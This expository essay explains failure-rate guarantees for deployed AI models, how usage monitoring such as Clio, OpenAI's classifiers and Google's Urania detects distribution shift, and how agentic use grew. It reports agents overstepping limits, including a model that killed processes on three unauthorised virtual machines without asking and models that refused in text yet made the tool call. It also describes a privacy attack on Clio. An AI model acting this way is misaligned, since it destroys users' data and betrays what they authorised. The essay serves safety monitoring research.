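# Usage monitoring as evidence that an AI deployment distribution has shifted

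## What a guarantee covers and what must be recorded with it

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models test them before release and often report the result as a rate, such as the number of disallowed answers per 100,000. This rate depends on what people ask the model to do. A model that seldom fails when it answers questions may fail more often once people let it send email or delete files. Usage monitoring, which measures what people do with a model after release, can show whether current use still resembles the use the developer tested. If it doesn't, the developer no longer has evidence for the rate, even if the model hasn't changed.

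The *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a safety document that OpenAI published in July 2026 for a new family of models, gives two very different rates for the same kind of failure in the same model. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced disallowed sexual content about 5% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07% for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The first rate is about seventy times the second, which is unsurprising because OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing which conversations they describe.

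### A failure rate over a pattern of use

A distributional guarantee, or guarantee for short, is a claim that a model's failure rate is at most *e*, with confidence 1 − *d*, for use drawn from a distribution *D*. Here *D* is the reference distribution: the pattern of use, real or assumed, from which the testers took their cases. If *x* is a case picked at random from *D*, the claim is that

P(the model fails on *x*) ≤ *e*.

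The confidence level describes the test rather than the model, because testers see only a sample, which by luck can make the model look safer than it is. With *d* = 0.05, testers who repeated the whole test many times would set the limit too low in at most 5% of the repetitions. A worst-case guarantee, by contrast, is a claim that the model fails on no input in a stated set, so a change in how often people send each input does not affect whether the claim is true.

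An invented company runs a chat assistant and defines a failure as any reply that could seriously harm a user who follows it. From one month of traffic, it samples 400,000 turns at random (a turn is one user message and the reply to it) and finds 27 failures, or 6.75 per 100,000. The usual calculation for rare events, based on the Poisson distribution, gives a 95% upper limit of 9.3 per 100,000. The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 10 per 100,000 for turns like those of that month. If it had found no failures, about 30,000 turns would have been enough to support the same claim, since (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 is roughly 0.05. The words "for turns like those of that month" are easy to leave out of a summary, but the arithmetic doesn't support the claim without them.

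Developers rarely publish a claim in this full form. The GPT-5.6 card comes fairly close. OpenAI estimates there that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would violate its harassment policy. To get the figure, it took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The card also describes the sample, which OpenAI drew uniformly from the conversations of ChatGPT users who let it use their data for model improvement, excluding conversations with images or other media. The card therefore gives a rate and a fairly clear *D*, but it does not state a limit that the rate must stay under, or a confidence that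 it will.

A reader can work out the missing parts of a guarantee from raw counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar exercise on 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. An automated monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) at severity 3 or above, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The Poisson calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.084%, or 1 in 1,200, with 95% confidence. This limit is probably too low, because the calculation treats the monitor's flags as the true failures and the tasks as independent draws, although tasks from one employee tend to resemble each other. OpenAI adds that the results don't directly measure safety for outside customers, whose use differs from that of its staff.

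### Three ways in which use can change

The overall failure rate is an average. Each kind of use has its own failure rate, and its share of the traffic (together the shares make up the usage mix) decides how much that rate counts:

overall rate = sum over all kinds of use of (share × failure rate).

Suppose that the invented assistant's traffic was 60% help with writing, 30% general questions and 10% health questions, with failure rates of about 2, 5 and 40 per 100,000, which give the test's average of 6.75. Then a flu season arrives, health questions grow to 25% of turns and writing shrinks to 45%. The average rises to 12.4 per 100,000, which is over the limit of 10. The company tested all three kinds of question, and the model still answers each as well as before, so the rise comes entirely from the change in shares.

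A new use category is harder to reason about because one of the failure rates in the sum is missing. Say the company connects the assistant to email and people start asking it to clear their inboxes. *Mind the GAP* (2026), an experiment with six models, provides strong evidence against using the failure rate from chat here, even though the model is the same. It found 219 cases in which a model refused in its text but made the tool call anyway, despite extra safety instructions in the prompt. Of these, 108 were legal scenarios, where mentions of privilege and confidentiality reliably triggered a refusal in the text but didn't stop the action. Under neutral instructions, the average share of safe tool calls ranged from 20% in education scenarios to 56% in human resources. These percentages come from test scenarios, so they can't be used to estimate rates in ordinary traffic.

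Now suppose the company tests the inbox feature and extends its guarantee to it. At first, users approve every deletion, but after some months many of them switch to automatic approval. The task is still "clear the inbox" and its share of the traffic may not have changed, yet a misjudgement that the user would have caught now destroys the message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a similar shift among users of Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the figure passed 40% by 750 sessions. The GPT-5.6 card describes a mistake that approval might have caught. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking and killed the processes running on them, whereas the same mistake made as a suggestion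 in a chat window would only have taken the user a moment to read.

None of these changes proves that the failure rate has exceeded its limit. The new inbox users may be safe, but the company can no longer claim that based on its old test.

### Task lists and operating conditions

To notice such changes, the company needs a baseline record, which is a written description of the use it tested. The simplest form is a fixed list of tasks with each task's share of use. Staff can count traffic against the list every month, and testers can draw cases from each entry. But the list includes only tasks that somebody thought of and groups the rest under "other". It can also miss changes in how a task is done, since the entry for clearing an inbox stays the same whether or not a person approves each deletion.

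Engineers of automated vehicles describe conditions instead, which they call the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines these in substance as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including limits of environment, geography and time of day. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The conditions do not include where the passengers are going or why. According to University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the maker must show that the vehicle is safe within the conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. If the evidence is too weak, the maker may have to restrict the conditions further.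 Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, adds continuous monitoring in service.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed the same discipline for AI models in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf argues that the risk of a general model is impossible to evaluate without a stated operating envelope, because the model has too many possible applications. The proposed description covers the application, the users, the interface or component through which harm could arise, the protected groups it could affect and the assets at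 stake, with a separate assessment for each application. In the driving standards, only a "level 5" vehicle has an unlimited domain, as iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* notes. Developers mostly offer general-purpose models much as if their domain were also unlimited, but test them on a limited sample of use.

The domain can also include what the system is allowed to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, gives the example of a robot that can physically cross a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it at certain hours by hospital policy. The paper argues that running outside the certified domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on that domain, whatever the robot can physically do.

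The comparison with vehicles has limits. An operational design domain only sets a boundary, and each trip is either inside or outside it. A guarantee over a distribution also depends on shares, and the flu season raised the share of health questions even though each one was inside the boundary. Conditions are also harder to observe in text than on a road. A vehicle can measure its own speed, but a person, or more often another model, has to judge from a transcript how closely someone was supervising. There are also too many combinations of conditions to test each one well. Ten tasks, four products, three levels of autonomy and three levels of stakes make 360 cells. A test of 30,000 cases spread evenly over them leaves about 83 in each, which even without a failure support a limit on that cell's failure rate no lower than about 3.5%. A workable record therefore uses conditions to mark the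 boundary and a short list of tasks, with their shares, to describe the usage inside it.

### The fields of the baseline record

The task field holds that short list. The record should also include the surface, meaning the product or channel through which people reach the model, such as a chat app, a coding agent or an API (the interface through which other companies build the model into their own software). Different instructions and safeguards can apply to the same request on different surfaces. OpenAI makes separate forecasts for ChatGPT conversations and for coding agents, and a single figure would probably not fit both.

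The record should go beyond a list of product features and specify each tool, whether it can only read or can also change things, and which actions require approval. It should also include the model's instructions. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately treacherous office tasks with and without a "confirmation policy", which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. A company could therefore double or halve the failure rate it had guaranteed by editing only this policy.

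Autonomy has its own field because permissions only set an upper bound on it. Anthropic treats autonomy as something that emerges from a deployment, shaped by the model, the user's supervision and the product's design. The entry should therefore describe observed behaviour, such as the share of sessions on automatic approval or the share of actions with a person involved. It should also name the measurement method, because the method can bias the result in one direction. Using Claude as the judge, Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls on its API had a human in the loop in some way, but its manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

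The description of the user group should specify which users were sampled. OpenAI's forecasts rest on data from users who let the company use it, and applying them to everyone else is an assumption, perhaps a harmless one, that should be recorded. The description should also include users' experience, as well as their age or profession, because approval habits change with experience.

The stakes field describes how bad a failure could be and whether anyone could reverse it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls on its API were irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical case. That low share is reassuring only if it stays low, and nobody can tell whether it has grown unless the starting figure is recorded.

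Exclusions are the uses that the testers left out, on purpose or because they could not reach them. The GPT-5.6 forecasts exclude every conversation with images. If people began sending the assistant twice as many photographs, the forecast would be just as well supported for text but would cover a smaller share of use.

The record should identify the exact model version and the dates of the traffic, because a product name is too imprecise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.979 on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, while the July card gives it 0.940 on a benchmark with the same name. OpenAI explains that comparison figures come from the latest version of each model and that the evaluations themselves vary somewhat.

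The record should also include the measuring method, for the same reason. In April OpenAI estimated that 56 per 100,000 of GPT-5.5's conversation turns might violate the harassment policy. The July figure for Sol was 8.6, about a sixth as high, but OpenAI warns that changes to the pipeline make the April estimates unsuitable for comparison. When it ran both models through the July pipeline, it found significant changes only for sexual content and mental health, not for harassment.

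### Choosing the unit

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit, and its value depends heavily on which unit is chosen. The unit can be a user, a conversation, a single turn within a conversation, a session (one stretch of work with an agent), a tool call (one request by the model to run an outside program) or a token (a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes).

Suppose an agent fails on 1 tool call in 10,000, independently each time. About 1 in 2,000 sessions of 5 calls will then contain a failure, compared with about 1 in 50 sessions of 200 calls. If people move from the short sessions to the long ones, the failure rate per session, which is what users care about, rises about fortyfold even though the rate per call stays the same.

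The unit also affects how large each kind of use appears. Suppose that of 1,000 users in a week, 950 chat and receive 10 replies each, while 50 each run an agent that makes 400 tool calls. Agentic use, in which the model acts with tools over several steps, is then 5% of users but 68% of steps, counting each reply and each tool call as one step. If the company stated its guarantee per step and its monitoring team counted users, the team would report a minor novelty when most of the activity under the guarantee was of a new kind. Converting one count into the other requires the number of steps per user, which is itself likely to change. The guarantee and the monitoring must therefore use the same unit.

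The product surface often determines what can be counted. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it runs the product. On its API it has no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls instead, which it notes over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row. Nearly half of those calls were for software engineering, but the share of customers' agents doing software engineering could be different. Where sessions are available, one user can still account for several of them. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 users.

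Where there is a choice, the unit should match the way harm arises. A turn suits offensive or dangerous text, since one reply can do the damage. A session suits agents, because a series of steps that each look reasonable can still end in lost data. A user is the right unit for harm that builds up over months. Tokens are a good measure of computing load but a poor unit for counting failures, because a long answer is not many times more dangerous than a short one.

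### A sample record

The record below belongs to the invented assistant, as it stood before the company added email.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | At most 10 seriously harmful replies per 100,000, with 95% confidence |
| Unit | Conversation turn, for failures and for shares of use |
| Tasks | Writing help 60%, general questions 30%, health questions 10% |
| Surface | Consumer chat app on web and phone; no API |
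| Tools and permissions | None; the model cannot search, send or change anything |
| Autonomy | One reply per message; the user carries out any action |
| User group | Adults with personal accounts who allow analysis of their chats |
| Stakes | Serious injury from wrong health advice; 16 of the 27 failures concerned health |
| Exclusions | Images, voice, users under 18, languages other than English |
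| Date and model version | Traffic of 1–31 March 2026; model build 4.2.1 with the system instructions of 24 February |
| Evidence and method | 27 failures in 400,000 turns, uniform random sample; upper limit 9.3 per 100,000; labels from classifier version 7 |

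## How developers analyse usage without reading conversations

To compare current use with a record like this one, the company has to find out each month what users are asking the assistant to do. Staff who read a sample of conversations would see private information, such as users' illnesses and their employers' plans, and could cover only a fraction of the millions of messages a large service handles each day. Since 2024 several large developers have relied on aggregate usage analysis, in which a model reads the conversations and staff see only results for groups of them. The changes in use that a developer can notice depend on how it forms these groups and on the smallest group it lets staff see.

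### Clio, step by step

Much of current practice goes back to Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024 (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Clio turns raw conversations into a browsable map of what people use Claude for.

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program can compute some directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user's overall request was. The answer is at most two sentences long, so a rambling exchange about a dishwasher is reduced to a line about repairing it.

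Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It places *k* centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic adjusts *k* to the size of the dataset and may use many thousands of clusters. It keeps the exact values secret because they would help an abuser work out how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own cluster.

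Next, a larger model names the clusters. For each one, it receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, and writes a short title and description that distinguish the first set from the second. Claude then sorts the clusters under several levels of broader headings. In one public example, a question about reducing the load on a graphics processor while training a model went into a cluster on developing large language models. That cluster came under machine learning, which came under a heading about explaining concepts and solving problems "across diverse fields". An analyst who saw only the top heading would learn almost nothing about that conversation.

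Four layers of protection keep private details from the analysts:

1. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Clio drops every cluster that falls below an aggregation threshold, a minimum number of both accounts and conversations.
3. The model that describes the clusters has the same instructions about private information.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

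Anthropic tested the layers by using an automated auditor on data from 5,000 conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

These results come from tests and don't amount to a mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats to show that an outsider could extract a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes attacks of this kind as possible but far too difficult for what they would yield. It also reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from Anthropic's published clusters and could not identify any. Annamalai and colleagues don't think this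 audit rules out their attack.

### How accurate the clusters are

Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real traffic, so Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations, which Claude wrote in 15 languages on subjects from 20 known categories. Clio summarised and clustered them without using the categories, then assigned each cluster to the category that fitted best. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

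Staff also checked 200 real conversations by hand, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary omitted some requests.

The 94% figure is good evidence that Clio can measure large, familiar categories, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a small new one. The test categories averaged about 5% of the data each, and Clio had the list of correct categories for the last step. A company checking whether 0.1% of its traffic has become something new has a harder problem, and a 6% error rate is sixty times that share.

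### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside research groups each used the system to investigate their own questions across about 250,000 conversations. Two groups studied the Claude.ai chat service and the third studied Claude Code.

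Anthropic's usage analysis now relies more on fixed questions. In its January report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) introduced standard measures, including task complexity and how much autonomy the user gives Claude. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) conceded that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and added a classifier that sorts the main output of a conversation into more than 30 types. Anthropic also replaced its seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling. Tax questions were about eight times as common in mid-April, when US tax returns were due, as on an average day in May, so a seven-day sample from that week would have given a poor picture of the spring.

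Anthropic warns its research partners that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a difference in size between two clusters can be an artifact of the method. The system also merges clusters that are too small to report, and it puts each conversation in only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to show what each category contains.

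Fixed questions can also produce misleading results. If the model must say what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations, so the outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. Distribution shift affected the questions too. Some worked well on WildChat but gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

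### OpenAI's fixed labels

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's published analysis, samples one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removes personal information from each message. A model then reads the message, with up to ten earlier messages for context, and assigns it to one of 24 predefined categories, such as translation, tutoring or computer programming. The researchers combine these categories into seven topics, including "Other/Unknown". Separate classifiers label other aspects of the message, including whether it is for paid work and which of 333 work activities it belongs to.

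The researchers see only the labels, never the messages, even after filtering. They checked the classifiers by comparing the model's labels with human judgements on WildChat, so it is again uncertain whether the results carry over to OpenAI's own traffic.

Because the list stays the same, analysts can compare one month's shares directly with another's or with a baseline record. With clusters, they would first have to match this month's clusters to last month's.

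### Google's differentially private framework

Clio and OpenAI's pipeline both depend on a model to remove private details, and nobody can prove that it always will. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, designed a system at Google that doesn't rely on this. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect a published result. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one conversation, and let *M* be an analysis that includes some randomness. Then *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

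P(*M*(*x*) is in *E*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*x′*) is in *E*) + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can tell from the result whether a particular conversation was in the data. If δ is zero, adding one conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely when ε is 0.04, and at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1. If δ is above zero, the probability can exceed that limit by up to δ.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise at three points. It finds the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those whose noisy size is below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a prepared list of about 200. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts. A second model writes the description from only the most frequent keywords, so it cannot leak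 the conversations themselves. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the three noisy steps.

In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) tested an attack designed to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. It scored 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.58 against an imitation of Clio without formal protection. The difference in this test is fairly small, and the stronger argument for Urania is that its bound also holds against attacks that nobody has tried. However, lowering ε to strengthen the protection made the clusters fewer and less precise, and the summaries covered fewer topics.

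Google has since applied the method to real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The researchers kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and left out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

The bound applies to each conversation, not to each person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that someone with several conversations can affect both the clusters and many of their statistics. For a person with *n* conversations, the effective ε is *n* × ε. A user with 50 conversations in the sample would have an effective ε of 2 instead of 0.04, so some results could be about seven times as likely with that user's data as without it.

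### What each design can discover

OpenAI's list has no category for conversations in which people ask the invented assistant to clear their inboxes, but the classifier still has to assign them one. It might use personal writing and communication, in which case the monthly report would show a slight rise in an old kind of use. If it used "Other" instead, the company could infer from that category's growth that something was new, but not what it was.

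Anthropic designed Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, so it could group the same conversations into a cluster with a title about sorting and deleting email. There must be enough of the new conversations to form their own cluster, though, because k-means otherwise assigns them to the nearest existing one. That cluster's title won't reveal them, since the model is instructed to choose a title that reflects most of the members.

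The results of clustering also depend on which facet the analysts choose. Clustering by task doesn't reveal a change in supervision, and neither does a task list. The company can detect that change only if someone thought beforehand to ask about autonomy.

Urania can also form a cluster around a new use, but it can describe the cluster only with words on its keyword list. If the list predates email agents, the description might include email and organisation but not deletion. Liu and colleagues propose a hybrid list that starts from public data and has a model add keywords from private conversations where the existing ones don't fit.

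Analysts can also discard a new use after the software has found it. Tucker-Ray and colleagues removed conversations that fitted none of their five categories. Among the recreational clusters, they kept only those that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs. This was reasonable for comparing known uses, but a monitoring team that filtered its data the same way would discard the conversations it was looking for. The invented company would do better to count its baseline tasks with fixed labels and regularly cluster whatever falls under "other".

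### The smallest visible share

An aggregation threshold hides small groups, including new ones. The size of the blind spot follows from a simple formula:

smallest visible share = aggregation threshold ÷ sample size.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 1,000 conversations and samples one million (illustrative figures, not any developer's actual settings). The smallest visible share is then 0.1%. If the service handles 100 million conversations a week, a new use could reach almost 100,000 conversations a week before it appeared in a report.

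If a hidden use made up 0.1% of the hypothetical assistant's turns and failed one time in ten, that use alone would cause 10 failures per 100,000 turns, the most the guarantee allows.

In practice, the smallest share that analysts can detect is usually larger than the formula gives. A use with a true share of exactly 0.1% will fall below the threshold in about half of all samples, by chance. If k-means splits a new use evenly over three clusters, the use has to reach 0.3% before any of them appears. Breaking the results down also raises the minimum. If the million conversations cover four weeks, each weekly figure draws on only 250,000, and the smallest visible share rises to 0.4%. The threshold for accounts can also hide a use that is large by volume. Forty people who run an agent all day may produce thousands of sessions and still be too few to report.

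Published minimums vary widely. The minimum of 50 in Google's image study is 0.0024% of the 2.1 million conversations. When OpenAI's researchers linked ChatGPT use to people's occupations, their data partner allowed no group of fewer than 100 users, about 0.08% of the roughly 130,000 in that sample. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future outside studies, after the Imperial College team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Doubling them without changing the sample sizes would double the smallest visible share.

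A larger sample can reveal rarer uses without weakening the threshold, which is a fixed number of people or conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, assuming about 1,000 tokens in each. At that price, analysing ten million conversations would cost about $4,900 and lower the smallest visible share in the example to 0.01%, provided the analysts also increased the number of clusters. Long agent sessions would cost far more. The company should also record the total share of conversations that the threshold removed. If the reported clusters cover 97% of the sample, the hidden uses make up at most 3% of it.

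### Safety runs and the launch of computer use

Anthropic also runs Clio without the aggregation thresholds or the final privacy check, for safety work. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results, which can be traced to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this version to users. In one case, this version grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated and removed them.

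A developer may therefore know about a use far too small to appear in its public reports. Anthropic also edits what it publishes. In the data from the 2026 pilot, it altered or removed fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study, mainly those describing how people had got around its safeguards. If a use is missing from a public report, outsiders can't conclude that it doesn't exist or that the developer is unaware of it.

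Anthropic's monitoring of computer use, launched in October 2024, is an early example of monitoring a new use category. The feature let an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a desktop computer through tools. Staff had mapped the risks and tried to provoke failures before the launch, but they didn't expect to have thought of everything. Afterwards, Claude identified conversations in which it had operated a computer, and staff ran Clio on a large sample of them. Anthropic's Trust and Safety team used the results to refine its safeguards, learn more about the possible harms and act against accounts that broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues describe how this monitoring was organised but don't report what the clusters contained or how common each was, so readers can't judge how well it worked.

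Filtering conversations before sampling them makes uncommon uses much easier to see. If computer use were 1% of traffic, a sample of one million computer-use conversations would give as much detail about it as a general sample of 100 million. Anthropic could filter this way because it had launched the feature and knew what to look for. If users found a new purpose for an old feature, Anthropic wouldn't know what to filter for and would have to rely on the general sample.

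### Traffic that stays out of view

Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their data. Anthropic excludes these accounts from all Clio runs, including those for safety. The 2024 results and the 2026 pilot also omit business customers. OpenAI's study covers only consumer plans. It excludes users who opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18 or weren't logged in, as well as deleted conversations and banned accounts. The last two exclusions could matter a good deal to a guarantee, since people may delete their most sensitive conversations and OpenAI bans accounts for misuse.

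Anthropic can't reliably join API requests into sessions, so a request to delete a file looks the same whether it is the first step of a task or the two-hundredth. The API data in Anthropic's economic reports covers only requests sent directly to the company. PPC Land notes that this channel is separate from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex, two cloud services through which customers can also use Claude.

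A developer also cannot assume that use elsewhere resembles its own traffic. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public collections of chats with other models. They found that one contained many requests for image-generation prompts, and the other contained more attempts to test a model's limits than Claude.ai traffic did. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no record of what people do with them on their own computers.

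If the invented company starts selling its model through an API and a cloud service, it will have to decide whether the guarantee covers those customers. It could limit the guarantee to the chat app, where it can compare current use with the baseline record. To include the API and cloud customers, it will need evidence from them, such as monthly counts by task and by level of autonomy, which they could produce without sharing any conversations.

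## How usage data recorded the arrival of AI agents

In January 2025, agentic use accounted for 0.3% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 400 AI models. By September 2026, its share was 76.8%. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) compiled these figures from OpenRouter's records. AI companies published several usage studies while the change was under way, and readers could have noticed it early or missed it almost entirely, depending on which numbers they followed.

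### The shift in one service's traffic

Borri and colleagues, who are economists, wanted to measure the effect of agents on hiring. They counted a response's tokens as agentic if the response ended with the model calling an outside tool, for instance to run code or read a file.

| Month | Agentic share | Agentic tokens (trillions) | All tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 2.23 |
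| May 2025 | 15.4% | 1.51 | 9.86 |
| June 2025 | 8.5% | 0.82 | 9.68 |
| September 2025 | 8.5% | 1.82 | 21.42 |
| December 2025 | 21.5% | 5.60 | 26.01 |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | 38.90 | 76.89 |
| June 2026 | 63.8% | 120.16 | 188.34 |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 76.8% | 371.10 | 483.26 |

From June to September 2025 the agentic share stayed between 8.2% and 8.7%, but the number of agentic tokens more than doubled. The share stayed flat because other traffic grew just as fast. A monitoring team that followed only the share would probably have concluded that agentic use had peaked in May and levelled off. From October the share rose every month. The rise followed the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the release caused it.

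Agentic use grew about 200-fold in the year to September 2026, while other kinds of use grew nearly sixfold. A developer's guarantee for conversations would have covered far more conversations than a year earlier, but a much smaller share of what its model did.

The change looks smaller when measured in requests than in tokens. OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.1% of its requests between June and October 2026 and found that agent tasks and coding each used about a third of the tokens. An average agent request used 48,282 tokens and an average coding request 61,007, compared with 9,477 for everything else, probably because an agent resends its accumulated history to the model at every step. Based on these averages, agent and coding requests together made up only about a quarter of all requests.

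OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and its customers are probably more technical than the average ChatGPT user, so the percentages don't apply to other services. Borri and colleagues also published them late, on 24 November 2026, more than a year after the share began to climb. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports that an earlier study of OpenRouter's traffic, *State of AI* (2026), had put tool calling at about 15% of tokens by late 2025.

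### Early signs in 2025

Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied tools built with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 that lets developers package a tool so that many different agents can use it. Stein collected 177,436 of these tools from public repositories and used a model to sort them into three types: perception tools, which read or search for information; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

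A download shows that somebody installed a tool, but an agent may never have called it. Stein also had download counts for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages in the collection, and those counts overrepresent programmers. Software tools made up about 90% of the downloads, compared with 80% of uses on a registry that records actual use.

Public tools can still give early warning of a new use. An unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tool to Claude four months later, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT four months after that. Someone who followed the public tools would have known that people wanted agents to manage their calendars before this use appeared in either company's chat traffic.

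Anthropic's own staff were already giving its coding agent, Claude Code, more freedom during 2025. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* charts figures on their use of it between February and August, taken from an internal study that December. The number of consecutive tool calls Claude made rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This period includes most of the summer when the agentic share on OpenRouter looked flat.

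The first large study of a general-purpose agent, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), also came out in December 2025. It analysed Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can book flights or send emails. The researchers had data on millions of users from Comet's launch on 9 July to 22 October, and classified all the agentic queries of a random 100,000 people who had used the agent. A query counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application. Web searches didn't count because they change nothing outside the conversation.

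In the Perplexity study, productivity tasks made up 36% of agentic queries, followed by learning and research (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). Programming was only one of nine subjects under productivity. About 55% of queries were for personal purposes, although the study excluded business customers. These results were evidence, before the end of 2025, that the change extended beyond programmers. Most other data on agents could have suggested otherwise, because coding agents dominate them.

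Yang and colleagues built their list of tasks by clustering queries and editing the clusters by hand. When too many queries fell under "Other", they clustered those again and added the missing categories. One resulting task, deleting or unsubscribing from emails, is close to what users of the invented assistant would later ask it to do.

The mix of tasks also changed as people gained experience, away from travel and media and towards productivity, learning and careers. A baseline recorded in a product's first month may therefore be out of date by the fourth, even if the same people are still using it. The people who received Comet first made nine times as many agentic queries each as those who received it at the general release on 2 October. Part of this gap probably reflects enthusiasm, but the first group had up to 15 weeks with it and the last group about three. If everyone had started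 on the first day they could, the difference in queries per person per day would have been less than twofold.

Anthropic's figures for its chat service showed the opposite trend. Its September 2025 report had described more users trusting Claude with entire tasks, as eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* noted at the time. Its January 2026 report found that conversations in which the user learns, asks for feedback or works through a task with Claude had grown to just over half of those on Claude.ai. Use of its API remained mostly automated, but someone who followed only the chat service would have concluded that people had begun to delegate less.

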